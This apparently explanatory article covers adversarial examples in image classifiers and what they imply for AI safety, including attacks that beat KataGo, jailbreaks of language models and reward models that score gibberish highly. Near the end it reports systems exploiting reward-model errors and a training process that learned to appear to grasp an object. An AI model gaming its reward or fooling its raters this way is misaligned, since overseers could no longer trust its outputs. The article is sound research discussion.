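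Waymo also claims to do better than people around school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the company as saying that human drivers in Austin had improperly passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year. There are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would divide each total by the number of stopped buses encountered. Even that comparison would measure obedience as well as perception, because a person may see the stop arm and drive past anyway.

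The share of unusual situations can also change when a company expands to new kinds of road. Waymo's published human benchmark excludes freeways, where its software later had a problem that could let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed an update to detect and avoid these zones.

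## Why do models that match human accuracy fail where people do not?

Training rewards a classifier for right answers, whatever evidence it uses. A network can therefore match human accuracy on ordinary images by relying on patterns that people never notice, and fail when those patterns change. This is the best-supported explanation of adversarial examples, but it does not cover all of them. Researchers have also blamed a shortage of training data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, a preference for texture over shape, and differences between artificial networks and the human visual system.

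### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the category, and that an attack works by changing them. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

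E[ y · f(x) ] > 0.

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the attacker has made the most harmful permitted change δ:

E[ min_(δ in S) y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both lower the loss.

To show that non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on photographs that all looked mislabelled:

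1. Take a training photograph from CIFAR-10, such as a dog, and choose a target category, such as cat.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the dog as a cat.
3. Label the result "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on nothing but such images.
5. Test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network should learn nothing about real cats. In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose the targets at random. In the other, each category always had the same target, so every dog was labelled "cat". A network that learned what people see in those images would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The table gives the percentage of ordinary test photographs that each network classified correctly. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version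 of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the categories. With random targets, part of the score could come from slight changes to features that people do use, though Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh, who found this effect is small. The version with fixed targets is more convincing, because a model that relied on the visible features would give the wrong answer.

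The same idea explains why an attack on one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar photographs find similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

In a reverse experiment, they rebuilt the training photographs so that only the features used by an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method, although making the images required a network that was already robust.

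*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a published exchange in which sceptical researchers tried to refute these experiments but instead replicated and extended them. In the same exchange, Preetum Nakkiran provided the best evidence that the explanation is incomplete by constructing adversarial examples that fool a network without using predictive features. These examples did not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable.

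Others dispute what the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes judging a feature's usefulness by whether it helps across different learning methods, not only in the supervised training that Ilyas and colleagues used. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents several features with the same units.

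### Robust learning needs more data

A network may also be fragile because it was trained on too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes whose examples have d features each. In a simplified version of their model, each feature averages +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite in the other, with random noise added. The classifier's weights w are the average of its training examples, with the signs reversed for those from the second class. It classifies a new example x by the sign of the score Σ wᵢxᵢ.

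Suppose that there are 10,000 features and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. These numbers are invented. After a single training example, the score for a new example from the first class averages 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,600, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can lower the score by

0.5 · Σ |wᵢ|.

The weights are still mostly noise, with an average size of about 4, so the attacker can lower the score by about 20,000 and reverse the answer. After 100 training examples, most of the noise has averaged out and the average size is about 1. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 5,000, which is not enough to reverse the answer.

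Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough for high ordinary accuracy in their model, but that every learning method needs more for robustness. The number of examples needed to withstand changes of size ε grows roughly as ε²√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. The proof also shows that a single perturbation can fool every classifier trained on the same few examples.

The experiments on photographs fit the theory. Under attack, an adversarially trained network classified almost all CIFAR-10 training photographs correctly, but only 47% of the test photographs. On the house numbers of SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

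On MNIST, by contrast, an adversarially trained network under attack was about 90% accurate on test digits and not much more accurate on training digits. Schmidt and colleagues explain this with a second model, in which every feature is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding then removes the attack completely, as it does with black and white pixels, if every change is smaller than 1, so one training example is enough for robustness as well as for ordinary accuracy. A linear classifier, which can't round, still needs many more examples to be robust.

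They tested this prediction by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed threshold filters, like those that adversarial training had produced in Mądry and colleagues' network. The network needed far fewer training digits to become robust. Against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1, it came close to the best published robustness even without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, the filters made no clear difference.

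Later work supports the view that data matters, but the scaling law that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10 predicts ever smaller gains from more training images.

Image processing can replace some of the training data needed for robustness. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added random noise to each image, then smoothed it with a filter that preserves sharp edges. Combined with adversarial training, this method ranked second on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with about 15% of the training data that the leading defences used.

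Random noise makes a network harder to attack, so part of the gain may not be real. On one of the smaller networks, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.3% to 67.2%. When the attack averaged its gradients over many samples of the noise, accuracy fell to 62.4%, which left less than half of the gain, about four points.

### Errors are never far away in high dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked whether even a very accurate classifier must have errors close to most inputs. They used an artificial task in which the classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point is on. The spheres are in a 500-dimensional space and have radii of 1 and 1.3.

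After training on 50 million points, a network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But projected gradient descent, restricted to the inner sphere, found errors an average of only 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, p its accuracy there, and d(E) the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any classifier, in n dimensions,

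d(E) ≤ O( Φ⁻¹(p) / √n ),

where O(…) means "up to a constant factor". Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.

A classifier's errors on a sphere are farthest from other points when they all lie in one cap around a pole. But in high dimensions, almost all of the sphere's surface is close to the equator. On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, a typical point is about 1/√500, or 0.045, from the equator, measured along the axis through the pole. A cap that covers 1% of the surface therefore extends to within 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10 of the equator, so it is close to nearly every point on the sphere.

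Gilmer and colleagues plotted this limit with the constant factor set to 1. The limit on the distance is then 0.10 for an error rate of 1 in 100 and 0.21 for 1 in a million, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only roughly doubles it. The networks they trained came close to this limit, whatever their design.

But robustness may still be possible, even on the spheres task. A simpler network whose design suited the problem learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that gives a nearly perfect classifier even under attack.

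The limit also doesn't apply to MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network that misread 0.7% of the digits, and the average L2 distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. They then defined a hypothetical set of errors with a flat cut across the direction in which MNIST images vary most. This set contained 1% of the images, but the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. Digits vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others, so a classifier could in principle keep its errors much farther from typical digits than real networks do.

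Schmidt and colleagues object that some geometric limits apply to every possible classifier, including human vision, so they can't explain why people correctly classify the images that fool networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

### Texture or shape?

Texture is one pattern that helps predict an image's category, but people rely mainly on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks chose among 16 categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and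 the three other networks between 17% and 43%.

Models may fail partly because texture is often enough to classify ImageNet photographs. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for classification. When they trained and tested the patch-based network on these images, its score fell to 10%. ResNet-50, trained on the same images, chose the shape 81% of the time in the test where shape and texture conflicted.

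The retrained ResNet-50 was also more accurate on every kind of distorted image tested except blurred ones. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both the retraining images and ordinary photographs, then further on ordinary photographs, raised it to 76.7%. These tests used random distortions, so they do not show that a preference for shape protects against a deliberate attacker.

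The original claim about texture now looks too strong. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that tests with conflicting clues force a network to choose between them, and that this choice does not necessarily show how much it depends on each. They suppressed shape, texture or colour and compared how this affected people and networks. Convolutional networks for ordinary photographs depended mainly on local shape, the form of small parts. Newer designs and training methods greatly reduced this dependence. Models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and models for medical images more on colour.

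The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. A network that recognises pieces of an outline, but not how they fit together, can depend on local shape and still classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant.

### Do feedback and uneven resolution protect people?

Human vision also works differently from a standard classifier. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, and later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. Blur away from the centre could remove part of a fine perturbation, and feedback could let the brain check its first guess.

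Experiments with briefly shown images suggest that feedback is not people's main protection. Elsayed and colleagues limited feedback by showing photographs only briefly, yet their attacks still misled people far less often than they misled networks that had not been used to create the attacks. But the short exposure may not have stopped feedback completely.

Models that imitate the visual system have had mixed results. ABS, whose search for the best drawing resembles feedback in the visual system, resisted L2 attacks well but not L-infinity attacks. Gilmer and colleagues cite a 2015 paper on imitating the eye's uneven resolution, *Foveation-based mechanisms alleviate adversarial examples*, by Luo and colleagues. It appeared five years before AutoAttack, so its claim needs testing against stronger attacks.

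The best-known biologically inspired design is VOneNet, which puts a simulation of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, in front of an ordinary network. Its makers reported in 2020 that this improved robustness to both white-box attacks and distortions without lowering accuracy on ordinary photographs. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to include seven such networks in a large comparison, but AutoAttack would not run on them because the front end altered or masked the gradient. They suspect that the earlier results overstated the networks' robustness. The failed runs don't prove that the networks are fragile, so their robustness remains uncertain.

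### Are more human-like models harder to fool?

Hoak and colleagues compared 118 other models on Brain-Score, a collection of 106 tests. Neural tests compare a model's internal activity with recordings from primate brains, behavioural tests compare its answers with people's, and engineering tests measure its accuracy on distorted or unfamiliar images. They then attacked the models with AutoAttack at budgets of up to 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. They kept the budgets small so the models' scores would differ instead of all falling to zero.

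A model's average similarity to people predicted its robustness poorly. Neural scores explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy between models. Behavioural scores explained 7% at the smallest budget and had no statistically significant relationship with robustness at the two larger ones. Engineering scores explained up to 27%, but they measure performance more than similarity to people.

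Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, including two that compare a model with the responses of early visual areas to textures, and several that use images whose shape and texture conflict. The paper's conclusion describes the best predictors as measuring a preference for texture over shape, but models score higher on the conflict tests when they choose the shape. This suggests that models with a stronger preference for shape tend to be more robust. It does not show that the preference causes the robustness, because the models also differed in design and training, and some strong correlations will appear by chance among 106 tests.

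Reznik and colleagues asked whether more robust models agree more with people. Across 17 robust networks, they found no significant link between accuracy under attack and agreement with people's answers on artificial images. The networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people, so robustness had not led them to categorize images in the same way.

They point out that adversarial training controls a model's answers only within a small distance of real photographs. Their images lay outside those regions, where the training objective doesn't determine which category an image belongs to. The 17 networks were also all fairly robust, so comparing them could miss a link that exists across a wider range of models. On MNIST, however, Golan and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network predicted people's answers better than ordinary networks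 when the two kinds of network disagreed.

### Which explanations apply to digits?

Reliance on texture can explain very little of the failure on MNIST, because the strokes have almost no surface pattern. Reliance on local shape is a more plausible cause, since a network could recognise a loop or a corner without using the layout of the whole digit. The texture experiments did not include digits, so they don't test this explanation on MNIST.

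Lack of data does not convincingly explain vulnerability to L-infinity attacks either. Schmidt and colleagues found that robust accuracy was nearly as high on test digits as on training digits, and that thresholding reduced the number of training examples needed. The finding does not extend to other norms, because they studied only L-infinity changes and thresholding makes a network easier to fool when an attacker can change a few pixels a lot.

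The geometric explanation fails more clearly, because the error rate alone does not determine how close a classifier's errors are to ordinary digits. In tests by Schott and colleagues, ABS and the undefended network had almost the same error rate on ordinary digits, but fooling ABS took an L2 change about twice as large.

The explanation that best fits the MNIST evidence is that models rely on predictive patterns that people ignore, although Ilyas and colleagues ran their main experiments on photographs. When Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel that identified each digit, an ordinary network readily learned to depend on it, whereas a person would have kept reading the strokes. ABS must account for the whole image, which makes such shortcuts less useful and may explain why its judgments matched people's best in the tests by Golan and colleagues. The same explanation applies to invariance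 failures, in which a network relies on a pattern that a small attack can't change. Tests based on pixel norms count these failures as robustness.

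## What does failure on MNIST show about larger systems?

MNIST networks show that a model can match people on ordinary inputs and still fail badly when a person or program searches for its mistakes. Some AI safety researchers expect the same of much larger systems, including those that developers use to train and check other AI. The digit results are a reason for concern about such systems, but they aren't enough to predict how robust future systems will be. Go programs and language models provide more direct evidence.

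### From digits to advanced AI

The argument has four steps:

1. Reading digits is one of the simplest perception tasks.
2. Years of work have not produced a model that is robust on it by human standards.
3. Robustness therefore does not come automatically as models become more capable.
4. When one AI system learns by trying to satisfy another, it will therefore find and exploit the other's errors.

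Published versions of this argument usually start from image classifiers in general, not from MNIST. FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research group, gave a detailed version in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It reviewed the limited progress of defences over nearly a decade and concluded that "transformative AI systems are likely to be exploitable". Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, made a similar case to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he showed a photograph of a cat that a classifier labelled as guacamole with 99% confidence. He said that any five-year-old could do better, but that more than 9,000 papers had made very limited progress on the problem. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for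 alignment in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

The fourth step mainly concerns reward models. To train a language model with human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of its outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that an optimiser could exploit weaknesses in a learned stand-in for human values.

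Suppose that a reward model gives one output in 100,000 a far higher score than it deserves. This rate is invented. Someone who checks a few random outputs will almost certainly miss the error. But if a program generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that the faulty one is among them is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N.

That is 0.1% for 100 outputs and 63% for 100,000. The difference is like that between adding random noise to a digit and deliberately attacking it.

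### Is MNIST a good test case?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and concluded that researchers should never test a defence on MNIST alone. One method had worked on MNIST only because the pixels at the edge of a digit image are almost always black and ordinary attacks change them. It failed on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border. Another method made attacks on MNIST noticeably harder but was useless on CIFAR-10.

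Tramèr and colleagues accepted that MNIST can be a poor choice, but they used it to study invariance failures because it was the only vision task on which models had become robust to norm-bounded changes of any real size. They expected the same failures on other tasks once models became robust enough on them. They also rejected the common view that robust classification on MNIST was nearly solved.

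These points weaken the case for trusting success on MNIST more than they weaken the argument from failure. If defences usually look better on digits than on photographs, a defence that fails on digits is unlikely to do well on photographs. So the first step of that argument holds, at least for attacks on pixels.

The move from the second step to the third is weaker. Most of the digit classifiers learned only from 60,000 small images, whereas people learn to read digits after years of seeing other things. The classifiers' failure shows that accuracy on one narrow task does not bring robustness, but it leaves open what much broader training would do. Nobody seems to have tested the newest general models properly on altered digits. FAR.AI itself notes that pre-training, in which a network first learns from other data, makes image classifiers more robust.

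### Would a real attacker make small changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what real attackers would want to do. They sorted attacks by what the attacker can submit:

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A copy that people can't tell from the original | No convincing example found |
| Any altered copy that keeps the content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
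| Anything that does not arouse suspicion | An advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries a certain message or program | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | An image or mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

Most papers on defences assumed that the attacker is given a random image and can change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues found no real product or service for which that limit made sense. The usual example was a stop sign with subtle changes that fool a driverless car. An attacker could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

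This is a good reason not to treat an MNIST score as a measure of security. It is a weaker objection to the argument about reward models, because a system in training is not limited to small changes either. It can produce any output that gets a high score, which puts it in the last row of the table. Gilmer and colleagues themselves describe adversarial robustness as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

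The closest parallel on MNIST is therefore not a slightly altered 4 but the random specks that the adversarially trained network confidently classified as a digit. Salvatore and colleagues studied how common such images are for networks trained on photographs. They started from random noise, adjusted the pixels until a network was more than 90% confident of a chosen category, and repeated this many times. They then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images filled:

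(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²,

where λ_j is the variance of the images along direction j. The result is 1 if the images differ in only one direction, and equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally in every direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. Larger training sets do not seem to remove the problem. For CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from a very large dataset, the images filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The figure was just as high when the text was a string of random letters. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower figures, but even the lowest were far above those for real photographs.

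The comparison probably exaggerates the difference from people, who also recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures. Images that start as random noise also keep much of the noise's variety. But the networks did confidently classify images that mean nothing to a person, and tests that limit pixel changes would not have revealed this, whatever the limit.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose

Go is a better test of whether more capable systems are more robust. The rules determine who wins, so nobody has to choose a norm or ask people what an image shows. FAR.AI also expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, because they are designed to beat an opponent.

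Researchers trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person. They used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program.

KataGo chooses moves by looking ahead through many possible positions, which protected it from one attack but not another. The first attack won 99% of games when KataGo did not look ahead, but lost when KataGo searched 32 positions. A later attack won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions, far more than the roughly 2,000 that are enough for strongly superhuman play.

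An early attempt to harden KataGo made attacks take more training but did not stop them. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an opponent that started from random weights needed as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time to win decisively against the original program, and 6% against the hardened one. Without any adjustment, the attack also won about 3% of games against two other Go programs, which is better than human professionals manage. A Go player on the team then adapted the strategy by hand and often beat one of those programs.

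These results show that superhuman average performance doesn't guarantee robustness. Greater capability can still help, since looking ahead completely defeated the first attack. Go programs are also narrow systems, and FAR.AI accepts that more general ones might be more robust.

### Do larger language models resist attack better?

Language models are much more general than Go programs, but people can still make them misbehave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both human experts and automated attacks can consistently get past the safeguards of leading AI systems. It cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against 19 systems in public use. That total excludes failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

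The same document reports that developers' work on robustness has made attacks take significantly more effort. This is progress, but it does not show that larger models are naturally harder to attack, because developers made their models larger and strengthened their safeguards over the same period.

General arguments do not settle the question either. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes several as dubious, including the argument that scaling will solve the problem because more intelligent models will resist attack, and the argument that more intelligence can't help because attackers become more capable along with defenders.

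FAR.AI proposed measuring how fast capability and robustness each improve as models grow, to see whether the gap between them will widen or close. Researchers have since fitted such a trend for robustness on CIFAR-10, but it covers small photographs, not conversations with a language model.

Measuring the trend for language models is hard. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked. In one case, he changed one character in the test code of a published defence, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell to 5%. But he knew of nobody who could reliably evaluate a defence for a language model. Researchers can't easily define a failure such as "gives instructions for a bomb" as a mathematical function, and an attacker can't change words by the tiny amounts that gradient methods use on pixels. However, there are far fewer possible text inputs than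 images, so language models may be easier to defend, even if nobody can confirm that a defence works.

### Does a reward model have to be robust?

There is direct evidence that reward models make exploitable errors. FAR.AI cites reward models for text that gave high scores to gibberish. Developers reduce this problem by penalising the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They train it to maximise

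E[ r(x) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ),

where r(x) is the reward model's score for output x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term, also used in training ABS, measures how far the two models' outputs differ. The penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is more reliable.

In a discussion of FAR.AI's post, one critic argued that a reward model only has to be accurate on the outputs that the language model currently produces, not on every possible output. If the language model starts to exploit an error, people will give the bad outputs low ratings, and the reward model will learn from these. Under this argument, poor robustness would increase the number of human ratings developers need, but it would not make training fail. The critic also mentioned direct preference optimisation, a method that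 learns from human preferences without a separate reward model.

A defender of the post replied that correcting most errors one by one could take an impractical number of human ratings. Adversarial training also corrects errors repeatedly, and it still leaves models vulnerable. The defender was most concerned about tasks on which developers want a model to far outperform people, because training would take much longer and collecting enough new ratings would be too expensive.

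The critic's argument is convincing as long as people can recognise a bad output and respond in time, but it fails when the system learns to fool them too. FAR.AI gives the example of a training process that learned to appear to grasp an object without doing so. Some errors also do more harm than others. A driverless car that exploits its reward model by circling the block is a nuisance, but this is less dangerous than a crash.

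### Which conclusion survives?

The MNIST results are a reason not to treat average accuracy as evidence of good worst-case behaviour, and the Go results extend this caution to systems with superhuman skill. It matters even when nobody intends an attack, because training can itself search for errors. Deliberate attacks are also a useful test for accidental failures because, as Carlini pointed out, if an adversary can't cause a failure on purpose, it is unlikely to happen by chance.

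Results from small digit classifiers can do little to make forecasts about adversarial robustness more precise. FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It called these probabilities subjective. By "solved" it meant that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, which is a much lower standard than human-level robustness.

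The warning affects how researchers design safety methods. Carlini advised them to avoid any approach that works only if someone first solves adversarial examples. FAR.AI likewise favoured methods that still work when some components are vulnerable. In one proposal, developers train a language model for a while, collect human ratings of its outputs and use them to correct the reward model. They then reset the language model to its earlier state and retrain it with the corrected reward model, so that it does not keep what it learned by exploiting the old one.
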